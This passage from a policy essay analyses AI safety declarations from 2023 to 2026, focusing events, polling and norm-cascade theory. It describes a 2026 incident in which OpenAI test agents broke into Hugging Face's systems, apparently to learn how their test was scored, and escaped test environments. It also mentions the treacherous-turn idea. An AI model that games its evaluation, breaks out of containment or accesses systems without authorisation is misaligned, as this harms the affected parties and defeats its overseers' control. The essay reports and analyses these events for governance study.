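Who has to comply also differs. Pinochet could order his own security forces to stop, but the governments that host AI companies make promises that private firms have to carry out, which Risse and Börzel consider harder. Compliance is easier to secure here than with child labour, for example, because there are only a few frontier developers and governments know where they are. But governments depend on these companies to tell them what their models can do. Risse and Börzel use the term "limited statehood" for places or policy areas in which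 a state cannot enforce its decisions. They had weak police forces in mind, but the term also fits a rich country whose officials cannot test a frontier model.

Finally, human rights can improve by degrees. A government that tortures ten people instead of a thousand has made progress. But if the campaigners are right about superintelligence, compliance in nine cases out of ten would be worth very little.

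### The declarations as texts

The first declaration came from a summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its signatories, which included the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to cooperate on research and on policies suited to the risk.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders signed a general declaration, and a larger group of ministers went further in a separate statement. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and gave as examples the ability to evade human oversight and to replicate autonomously. They wanted proposals to discuss before the next summit, in France. No other summit text has come as close to a red line. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement.

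Later declarations left out the thresholds. The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 dealt mainly with access to AI, work and energy use. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough about national security. Both countries, along with China, signed the next declaration, in New Delhi in February 2026. It covered safety as one of seven themes and described its initiatives as voluntary. An American official at the New Delhi summit rejected global governance of AI altogether, so his government evidently did not think signing would oblige it to do much.

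Two more texts followed in the autumn of 2026. Norway and Finland led the September call, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Paris Call came in November, and its full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Text | Signatories | What they do in it | Deadline | Follow-up |
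|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Acknowledge risks, resolve to cooperate | None | Further summits, an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Recognise severe risks, set out to define thresholds | Proposals on thresholds before the next summit | Network of national AI safety institutes |
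| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China and India | Affirm priorities, note earlier commitments | None | Next summit in India |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first count | Recognise aims, take note of voluntary initiatives | None | Next summit in Switzerland |
| September call, 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | Call on companies and governments to act, and on UN members to explore a new institution | None | Open to other leaders |
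| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | Commit to common evaluation, incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms | None | British plan to take AI norms to the G20 |

None of the six contains a prohibition.

Published counts for the September call differ. A press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. This matches the list of names, which includes the president of the European Commission and both Finland's president and its prime minister. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries plus the Commission. Counting Finland twice gives that number, although a country may also have joined overnight. The Future of Life Institute wrote of "22 countries", probably counting names. Eleven of the 20 countries are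 clearly European; the others include Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the September call. Britain, France and Japan later signed the Paris Call, as did Sierra Leone, which had not signed the September call either. The Paris Call's preamble lists the September call among the efforts that laid the groundwork, so these four governments have acknowledged that text without signing it. Of the 20 countries behind the September call, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed in Paris, according to the Dutch government's list. That list corrects an early press count of six countries and ten companies by adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

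### What the two texts of autumn 2026 commit anybody to

The September signatories refer to AI systems that have recently got around safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems, an allusion to incidents such as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Their main demand is that companies develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing". But only governments can make testing mandatory for all companies, and the leaders do not promise to pass such a law.

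They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This revives the Seoul thresholds in a weaker role, since crossing one would lead states to meet but would not break a rule, as crossing a red line would. In the Finnish press release, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, went beyond the statement he had signed, which does not mention the pace of development. He said that the most advanced models must develop only at a pace that leaves people in control.

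The Paris Call uses stronger verbs. Governments and companies "commit" to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. Companies commit to mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use, which matters because many of the risks arise before public release.

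Most of these commitments contain loopholes. Companies will support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with their existing practices. All signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so a developer in a country without such standards has little to comply with. The shutdown promise covers only operations within the company's control, so it does not cover a model that has copied itself elsewhere, which is the case the campaigners fear. The signatories say only that they see value in exploring whether a lasting mechanism for reporting incidents would help.

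The American government did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, as Stanciuc reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. A state that makes a promise usually has to get firms to act on it, whereas the companies that signed have to keep a promise they made themselves. But no government that signed can easily compel an American developer to keep that promise.

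### Testing two signatories: Norway and Britain

A government may sign a declaration as a concession or out of conviction, and telling which requires looking at what it does elsewhere. Observers can check whether it has spent money on the matter, changed its law, repeated the argument at home and to unsympathetic audiences, or accepted some harm to its interests, such as lost investment or a quarrel with an ally. Accepting harm is the hardest of these to fake and talk is the easiest, although Risse and Ropp count regular reference to a norm in official business as part of prescriptive status.

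| Test | Norway | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | General AI research money, promised before the call | A well-funded testing institute since 2023 |
| Law | AI safety strategy in preparation | Promised binding rules, not delivered by autumn 2026 |
| Repeated argument | Strong | Strong since September 2026 |
| Cost borne | Little | Little |

Støre does well on repetition. Five days before the September call, he told the news agency NTB that the state would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). He helped launch that call, raised the subject at the UN and signed in Paris. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), issued three days after the Paris Call, covers AI security and international governance,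 but also computing power and defence. It therefore serves Norway's wish for more AI as well as its wish for control.

*Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reported that the Norwegian government was working in October on a new strategy for AI safety. A strategy is a weaker commitment than a law. Even a Norwegian version of the AI Act would be poor evidence of conviction, because Norway adopts much of the EU's market legislation through the European Economic Area. In 2023 the government promised a billion kroner for AI research, but that was three years before the call, and the money was not mainly for safety.

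Norway has no frontier AI company to restrict, so it gives up little by demanding limits. It would give up more by excluding an AI developer from its sovereign wealth fund, which is among the largest shareholders in the world and has big holdings in American technology companies. The fund has long excluded some firms on ethical grounds, but in November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended new exclusions pending a review, after the finance minister had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest technology companies. The dispute was about Israel, not AI safety, but it shows how reluctant the government would be to sell such shares. Excluding a reckless AI developer would therefore be strong evidence of conviction.

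Britain has spent more, giving 100 million pounds to a frontier AI taskforce in 2023. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the Labour government kept after taking office in 2024 but renamed the AI Security Institute. A concession made to please the guests at one summit would probably not have survived a change of government. But the institute also serves British security interests, so the spending doesn't show whether Britain was following a norm or its own interests.

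Britain's record on argument is good but recent. The foreign secretary backed the AI companies' warnings at the Security Council in September, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that London wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027. Its record on law is weak. Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and legislators were still asking for them in the autumn of 2026. One possible reason for the delay is that Britain, unlike Norway, would bear a direct cost from such rules, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the government seeks American investment in AI.

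Both governments seem to believe that frontier AI is dangerous and needs outside testing. Neither has acted as if it believes anything should be forbidden, and the British government rejected a ban on superintelligence in the same month that it warned the Security Council. The tests also don't show who persuaded them. Støre referred to warnings from inside the companies, and the summer's incidents would have worried a government even without the campaigns.

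### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

CeSIA said that the Paris Call falls short, and the text supports that criticism. It sets no penalty for signatories that break their word, no deadlines, and no common limit on risk, so each company can keep its own thresholds. CeSIA had earlier listed a shared statement by AI companies as one sign of real progress. The Paris Call is such a statement on a generous reading, but the group evidently had a stricter text in mind.

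The Future of Life Institute took a similar view of the September call. Aguirre (2026) welcomed it in *Statement* and set out what he thought governments should do immediately: license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable for harm and their executives criminally liable for serious harm, keep unsafe companies out of the market, and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. Each of these measures would require a government to give something up, and the signatories promised none of them.

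Part of the case for weak texts is historical, since binding treaties have followed some of them. Risse and Sikkink recall that the delegates who adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948 understood it as a statement of principles, not a binding treaty. The two general treaties based on it entered into force in 1976. Ozone diplomacy moved much faster. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states agreed to cooperate on research and exchange information but did not limit any chemicals. They added limits in Montreal two years later. The Paris Call resembles the Vienna Convention in this respect. Regulators would need common evaluations and incident reports to set a threshold that companies could not dismiss as arbitrary.

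The AI summits provide a good counterargument, which is that weak declarations do not become stronger on their own. Ministers in Seoul promised to work on thresholds, but the next summit, nine months later, focused on other subjects, with little embarrassment for anybody. Weak declarations can also use up the attention that a stronger one would need, since a leader who has just signed a declaration can claim to have acted.

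In the spiral model, what a promise leads to depends largely on whether critics keep quoting it, which requires a promise that can visibly be broken. The best candidate in the Paris Call is the agreement to publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository. Anyone can check whether the repository exists, what is in it and which signatories have contributed nothing. Britain's G20 summit in 2027 would be an obvious occasion to ask these questions.

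## Moral shocks and focusing events

The September call came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Many campaigners expect such events to achieve what years of briefings and petitions have not. Social scientists have tested similar expectations in studies of oil spills, earthquakes and animal experiments, mostly using the concepts of moral shocks and focusing events.

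### Recruiting people and opening an agenda

A moral shock is an event or revelation that outrages people enough that they are inclined to act. The sociologists James Jasper and Jane Poulsen used the idea in 1995 to explain how movements recruit strangers. They compared American anti-nuclear protesters, who had mostly joined through friends or earlier activism, with animal rights protesters, many of whom had known no activists. These recruits had joined after seeing or reading something that horrified them, such as a photograph of an animal in a laboratory. Wrenn makes the same argument about vegans in *A Month of Vegan Research*, writing that most people who become vegan know other vegans, but a moral shock may reach those who don't.

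Outrage alone seldom leads people to join a protest. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied a Dutch community around the time of a peace demonstration in 1983 and found that about three-quarters of residents sympathised with its aims, but only about 4% went. Whether somebody in the movement had asked them to go mattered a great deal. Wrenn (2013), in *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy*, questioned how well shocking images work.

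The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that is harmful or reveals a possible future harm to a particular area or group, and that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. He calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will attract (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021).

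Moral shocks bring a movement recruits, while focusing events put a subject on a government's agenda, and some disasters do both. A photograph on an activist's street stall can turn a passer-by into a campaigner without any legislator noticing. An earthquake outrages hardly anybody, because nobody caused it, but legislators soon hold hearings about it.

### How the Exxon Valdez spill led to a law

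John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, described policymaking as three separate streams: problems competing for attention, solutions specialists have already worked out, and politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the national mood. New policy becomes possible when somebody joins the three, and a disaster can open a short window for doing so.

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled roughly 37,000 tonnes of oil. Television pictures of oil-soaked otters and seabirds held the public's attention. The cause was easy to understand, and Exxon was easy to blame, especially because the ship's captain had left the bridge. Congress already had proposals because its members had been arguing about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and environmental organisations and Alaskan fishermen pressed them to finish the legislation.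 The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with ending the deadlock.

American school shootings attract wide attention and cause great grief, but they do not often change policy. People disagree about whether the cause is guns, mental illness or poor security, and each side responds to a shooting by heavily promoting its own explanation. Events may speed up policymaking by making causes less ambiguous, an idea that Birkland (2018) found appealing but in need of careful examination.

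People blame someone for a disaster only if they think somebody could have prevented it. Those responsible therefore have a reason to call it unforeseeable, which shifts the blame from human error to chance.

### Which disasters changed American policy

| Event | What usually followed |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Hearings on relief; in quiet years, work on research and prevention |
| Hurricanes | Hearings on relief, in quiet years too |
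| Oil spills | A long deadlock, then the 1990 law after the Exxon Valdez |
| Attacks on aircraft | Large changes in airport security worldwide after September 2001 |
| School shootings | Much attention, seldom new policy |
| COVID-19 | A huge effect on the agenda, few lasting lessons by 2021 |

The difference between earthquakes and hurricanes is the most useful one for campaigners. Birkland's lecture slides, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, summarise his study of what witnesses told Congress about each. Straight after either kind of disaster, witnesses mainly discussed relief. In hearings that no particular disaster had prompted, earthquake witnesses turned to the federal programme for reducing earthquake risks, but hurricane witnesses still talked about relief. Earthquakes, unlike hurricanes, had a community of scientists and engineers who wanted something specific from Congress. AI campaigners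 already have such groups, so they are better placed than the people who worried about hurricanes.

Public attention usually fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, learns what a solution would require, and loses interest. Birkland is less pessimistic because some events have produced lasting institutions, but the window for policy change is short. DeLeo and colleagues report that a single event tends not to open a window at all. Windows open more often after a government has built up experience with the same problem or watched its neighbours do so. Even a new law is poor evidence of learning, because many such laws just give more money to existing agencies.

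The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 is probably the best precedent for an international response to a technological failure. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. Although the accident was severe and had a clear cause, it did not lead to a general prohibition of nuclear power. Italy gave up nuclear power after a referendum in 1987, but most countries with reactors kept them.

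### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models, during a test of their abilities. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later investigated the agents' behaviour. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored.

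The break-in fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event quite well. The public and most policymakers learned of it on the same day, and it revealed a possible future harm much greater than the damage it did. It was weaker as a moral shock, because a hacked company is hard to pity and the agents' apparent motive was closer to cheating on an exam than to malice.

A month later, OpenAI's own technical report undermined the defence, implied by the word "unprecedented", that nobody could have seen the attack coming. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them while its models were already exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. Fifteen state attorneys general demanded that evidence be preserved, according to Stanciuc. On 16 November California sued OpenAI,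 alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI is therefore a plausible villain, although it disclosed the incident and published evidence against itself.

People agree much less about the cause. If the test environment was too weak, developers need better isolation, which most of them would accept. If the training taught the agents to pursue a score by any means, regulators need access to the training. If such capable agents are too dangerous to build, the remedy is a ban. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its root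 cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and public attention may not last that long.

### What changed in language and what changed in rules

During the UN week in September, discussion of AI safety was full of references to the break-in. Leaders alluded to such incidents in their call. On the same day, the UN's scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The Secretary-General asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, said that companies' products were "escaping containment and committing crimes". ControlAI's Andrea Miotti wanted governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot", in the words of the summary of *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026). Volker Türk had spoken of AI that escapes its testing environment without naming a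 system, but his listeners would probably have known which one he meant.

These people had formed their demands before the break-in. Ministers in Seoul had named the evasion of human oversight as a danger in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute had asked for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. The July incident gave them a case to cite. A sceptical minister could no longer dismiss escape from human control as a thought experiment and had to explain why this case was minor or fixable.

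Binding rules have changed much less. The September call and the Paris Call do not require any government to forbid anything, and the main legal consequences have come under existing laws, through California's lawsuit and the European Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The lawsuit could still matter a good deal. If a court finds that a developer should have foreseen such a break-in, later developers will find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen one, and their insurers and investors will notice. But the court would decide what OpenAI owed the public when it ran the test, and a developer could meet that duty while continuing towards superintelligence.

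The AI campaigners clearly have two of the five elements that the Exxon Valdez campaigners had, attention and organised groups, and they have a villain of sorts. They lack an agreed cause, and instead of one ready proposal they have four competing ones: incident reporting, licensing, a halt to AI that improves itself, and a full ban. Incident reporting has the best chance because it makes sense whichever explanation of the cause is correct, and because governments adopted much the same measure after Chernobyl.

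### The school strike in Minab

A far deadlier event in 2026 has helped the campaigns less. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The American military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir that helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Whether AI contributed to the deaths is disputed. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

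Minab is a stronger moral shock than the break-in because the victims were children and their injuries need no technical explanation. But people outraged by the strike have good reason to blame the war, the government that started it or the officers who approved the target, and may never think about AI, whereas nobody doubts that AI agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in. Minab is also uncertain support for any particular red line. If the cause was old data and a human approved the strike, then a ban on weapons that choose targets without human approval would not have saved the school. A rule on how carefully people must check an AI system's suggestions might have, but such a rule is hard to express as a slogan.

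Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51% of American adults opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Among the youngest adults, 69% were opposed. The pollsters interviewed people from 19 to 23 March, about three weeks into the war. They had published no earlier results for the same question, so the poll does not show whether the war changed public opinion.

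### Polls before and after the break-in

Quinnipiac provides the best comparison of opinion before and after the Hugging Face incident, because it asked Americans three times whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, before the break-in. At the end of September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure, it was 53%, which the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as little changed.

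That question is about daily life, so it may miss fears about rogue agents. In the September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but the March release gives no comparable figure. Even after the most widely reported escape so far, 52% of Americans polled were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous agents.

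Anger would be the more telling measure of moral shock. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. The second survey came after the break-in, but the rise may also reflect job fears, deepfakes and data centres over the twenty months between the surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center could run a cleaner test by repeating the questions from its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which it finished interviewing 1,320 adults on 19 July, two days before the disclosure.

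Polls on stopping AI development are not directly comparable when their wording differs. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. In Quinnipiac's September poll, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. Support for stopping has probably not halved. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down, which is not an option in a yes-or-no question about a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, although most worried that models would act on their own to harm people. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing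 too fast.

Most Americans already supported stricter rules before July, so there were few people left to persuade. The incident may still have made the subject more urgent to those who already agreed, or to legislators, but these polls do not measure that. Campaigners for a ban have a different problem, because the public would rather respond to alarming news by going slower than by imposing a ban.

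### Could accidents bring about a ban?

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have argued that AI accidents could serve as warning shots, and that preventing them might therefore be dangerous. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, set out the argument before rejecting it. In outline it has four steps:

1. Humanity may survive only if governments ban research that makes AI more capable.
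2. People are unlikely to support a ban unless they can see harm from AI.
3. Accidents make the harm visible, and more frequent or severe accidents do so better, up to the point where they cause chaos.
4. Work that prevents accidents therefore makes a ban less likely, and it may be better to let accidents happen and use them.

Many AI researchers would dispute the first step, because they expect technical work to make advanced AI safe. The second is too strong as a claim about public opinion, because many Americans supported a pause in 2025, when there had been no comparable accident. It is more plausible as a claim about governments, which rarely give up something valuable because of a forecast.

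The record of 2026 is discouraging on the third step. The break-in led to speeches, a lawsuit and proposals for reporting, but it did not measurably change how Americans expect AI to affect them. Sterri and Skjelbred anticipate this outcome, pointing out that people who profit from AI can describe a small accident as a fixable glitch. A very large accident might come too late to matter. A useful warning shot therefore has to be an accident of intermediate size, which nobody can arrange.

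They consider it an even bigger problem that there may be no serious warning shots at all. A system that intends harm could behave well until it is too powerful to stop, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. In July, the agents misbehaved openly and long before they could threaten humanity, which weakens this objection but does not remove it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

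The fourth step combines two very different strategies, citing accidents that happened anyway and letting accidents happen. The first, which ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute use, harms nobody. The second exposes people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come, and Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this is permissible. They also see a practical problem, because people will not listen to a group that exploits an accident it did nothing to prevent. The Hugging Face case suggests another problem. Much of what outsiders know about the agents' motives comes from safety researchers, and without them OpenAI would have had much more freedom in how it described the incident.

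### The alternative of unrest over automation

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about lost jobs. In their plan, AI replaces workers quickly, labour movements in many countries turn against it, and governments agree to freeze AI at a level that no longer threatens employment. As a side effect, the freeze would protect humanity from more powerful systems. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch than a hacked website is, and it affects people who have never thought about superintelligence.

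The plan requires the job losses to happen quickly. If they come slowly, governments can buy off discontent gradually, and workers may blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that campaigners might temporarily have to oppose policies that soften the effects of job loss, such as labour protections or a basic income. They defend this as less wrong than allowing accidents, since business ethics generally permits firms to replace workers with machines. That defence applies to a firm that wants to cut its costs, but it is much weaker for a campaigner who wants workers to suffer so that they will protest.

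Workers would also have to see themselves as victims. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that their own job might become obsolete. This could change quickly if layoffs spread. In the British trial of campaign messages, those about job losses moved people more than those about extinction.

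Angry workers might not ask for a ban on research, either. When Hollywood's screenwriters struck in 2023, they won limits on how studios may use AI in writing, but not on the technology's development. That was sensible for a union, whose members care about what happens in their workplace. Sterri and Skjelbred mention the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, as an example of the anger that automation can cause. That precedent is discouraging, because the British government sent troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

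Timing is the plan's weakest point. Sterri and Skjelbred expect mass automation before catastrophe because investors need to see profitable products before they pay for more capable models. But a company can satisfy its investors with one model while it tests a more powerful one, and the July break-in happened during testing. They also acknowledge that sudden unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, make international agreement harder, and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. The plan also needs some members of the safety community to speed up automation while others organise its victims. It would fail if the public found out, and it has already been published in a journal.

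### How harmless incidents can weaken the response

People who hear the same alarm repeatedly without coming to harm tend to stop reacting, which psychologists call habituation. Organisations do something similar. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets after several flights. The shuttle had returned safely each time, and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley later found in experiments that people who had escaped a disaster by luck often judged the same situation less risky afterwards.

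Aguirre said in September 2026 that the public was hearing of a new AI incident "almost daily", and offered this as proof that companies cannot regulate themselves. A listener could as easily conclude that agents often escape without causing much harm. Birkland's definition of a focusing event also includes rarity, so the tenth escape is less of a focusing event than the first, even if the agents are more capable and the danger is greater.

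Repeated incidents can dull the response, but accumulated experience also tends to open policy windows. The response probably depends largely on whether people can see the incidents as a series that is getting worse. Epidemiologists can see when a disease is getting worse because they count cases the same way every week. DeLeo and colleagues point out that rapidly rising counts put swine flu and Ebola on the agenda much as a sudden disaster would have. AI incidents have no such count, because companies decide for themselves what to disclose and how to describe it. A common definition and compulsory reporting may therefore do more to help establish a future red line than another dramatic escape would, provided governments adopt them while the public is still alarmed.

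## Tipping points: how many states, which states, and where AI prohibitions stand

Public alarm about AI helps campaigners only if governments turn it into prohibitions, so campaigners want to know how many states they need for a cascade, and which ones. Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb is about a third of all states, or about 64 of the United Nations' 193 members.

### Where the one-third figure comes from

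Finnemore and Sikkink offer the figure as a tentative hypothesis and illustrate it with two cases. In 1930 twenty countries had women's suffrage, about a third of the states that then existed. In May 1997 about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines, again about a third, and the number rose sharply until governments signed a treaty in Ottawa that December. (Their article has 124 states ratifying the treaty that month. This is a slip, because states only signed it then, and the usual count is 122.)

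In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova (2019) compares the landmine treaty with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs that scatter many smaller ones. She argues that both norm cascades began earlier than other scholars expected.

| Point in the campaign | States supporting a landmine ban | States supporting a cluster munition ban |
|---|---|---|
| One government announces separate treaty talks | 29 (April 1996) | About 30 (November 2006) |
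| First conference | 50 (October 1996) | 46 (February 2007) |
| Later declarations | 97 (June 1997) | 65 (May 2007), 82 (February 2008) |
| Signing ceremony | 122 (December 1997) | 94 (December 2008) |
| New signatures in the following year | 8 | 10 |

Until March 1996, about one new state a month endorsed a landmine ban. The rate rose to more than three a month from then until October, and to about six a month over the next eight months. By the time 60 states supported the ban, adoption had been speeding up for a year. Petrova therefore places the tipping point at the moment when Canada, and later Norway, announced separate talks. When each country made its announcement, about 15% of states supported the ban in question, about half the share Finnemore and Sikkink proposed.

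Some of this acceleration may come from changes in what she could count. The early landmine figures are for statements and national policies, the October 1996 figure is for states attending a conference, and the June 1997 figure is for states endorsing a declaration. A government might have made up its mind months before it had anything to endorse, so neither 15% nor a third is an exact measurement.

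A more serious weakness is that scholars identify tipping points afterwards, by looking for when adoption sped up in campaigns that succeeded. Their cases would not include a norm that stalled at 40% of states. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, negotiated in 2017, had more than 70 parties by the end of 2025, over a third of UN members, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest that a treaty's entry into force could serve as a rough marker of critical mass, since treaties specify how many states must ratify them before they take effect. The landmine treaty needed 40 ratifications and reached that number in September 1998, nine months after 122 states had signed. By that marker, the norm reached critical mass after most of the cascade was over.

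### Which states matter most

Finnemore and Sikkink add that numbers are not enough, because some states are critical, meaning that the norm fails in its purpose without them. Britain and France were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines, unlike states that neither made nor used them. The two countries' decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may well have contributed to the cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink also count states with unusual moral standing as critical. South Africa under Nelson Mandela, for example, influenced other African governments when it backed the ban.

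A norm cascade does not need every critical state. The United States at first supported banning landmines and then refused to sign the treaty, but the norm spread without it. The ban could survive the American refusal because its benefits are divisible. If Mozambique clears its minefields, fewer people there are maimed, whether or not the American army uses landmines in Korea.

### How one government can stop a cascade

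The counts do not explain why adoption speeds up. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers a simple mechanism, using a riot as the main example. A person's threshold is the share of the crowd that has to join before that person does. One person will break a window alone, while others will join only after many people have. Governments could behave similarly if they are willing to annoy a powerful ally only when other governments do too.

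Suppose there are ten states, and each adopts a prohibition once a certain number of others have done so.

| State | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others needed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | Never joins |

States A and B adopt the prohibition unprompted. C will adopt it once two others have, so it becomes the third. Three adopters are enough for D and E, which brings the total to five. F joins, then G, then H and I together, and the cascade ends with nine states.

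If C needs three other states to adopt first instead of two, A and B still adopt, but C waits and nobody else moves. The campaign ends with two states instead of nine. If a scandal or a change of government then led any waiting state to join, there would be three adopters and the cascade would start again.

In Granovetter's notation, r(t) is the share of states that have adopted by round t, and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or lower. The share in the next round is r(t+1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops when F(r) = r. With the original thresholds, the share rises from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. With the more cautious C, F(0.2) is 0.2, so no states adopt after the first two.

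The thresholds in the table put this example's tipping point at two or three states out of ten. Other thresholds could put it at one or six, so the model gives no reason to expect a tipping point at a third of states or any other fixed share. Granovetter also warned against inferring what people want from what a group does. An observer of the failed campaign might report that eight governments opposed the ban, when seven of them were willing to join under the right conditions.

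Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models Revised*, describe how a group that is keen to act can stall because everyone waits for somebody else to start, while everybody in a much less keen group can eventually join. They also found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to any one threshold. For states, elections are one source of such randomness. A Norwegian government took office in October 2005, having pledged to work for a ban on cluster munitions, and thirteen months later it announced the talks that produced the ban.

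The model fits a superintelligence ban poorly in two respects. First, it gives every state equal weight, but the United States and China might each be waiting specifically for the other, in which case a hundred other adopters would sway neither. Second, it assumes that joining becomes more attractive as others join. With superintelligence, each rival that drops out may increase what the others could gain by continuing. Having fewer rivals would also make the race less frightening, so the incentive could go either way, and governments should not assume that early adoptions will lead to more.

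### The 25 per cent experiment

Campaigners sometimes cite a lower and more precise figure, 25%, from an experiment. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants were paired at random, and both typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on a single name.

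The researchers then added confederates who persistently used a different name. When confederates made up less than 25% of a group, they failed, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. At between 25% and 31%, they won over most of the others every time. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and in one pair of groups a single additional confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

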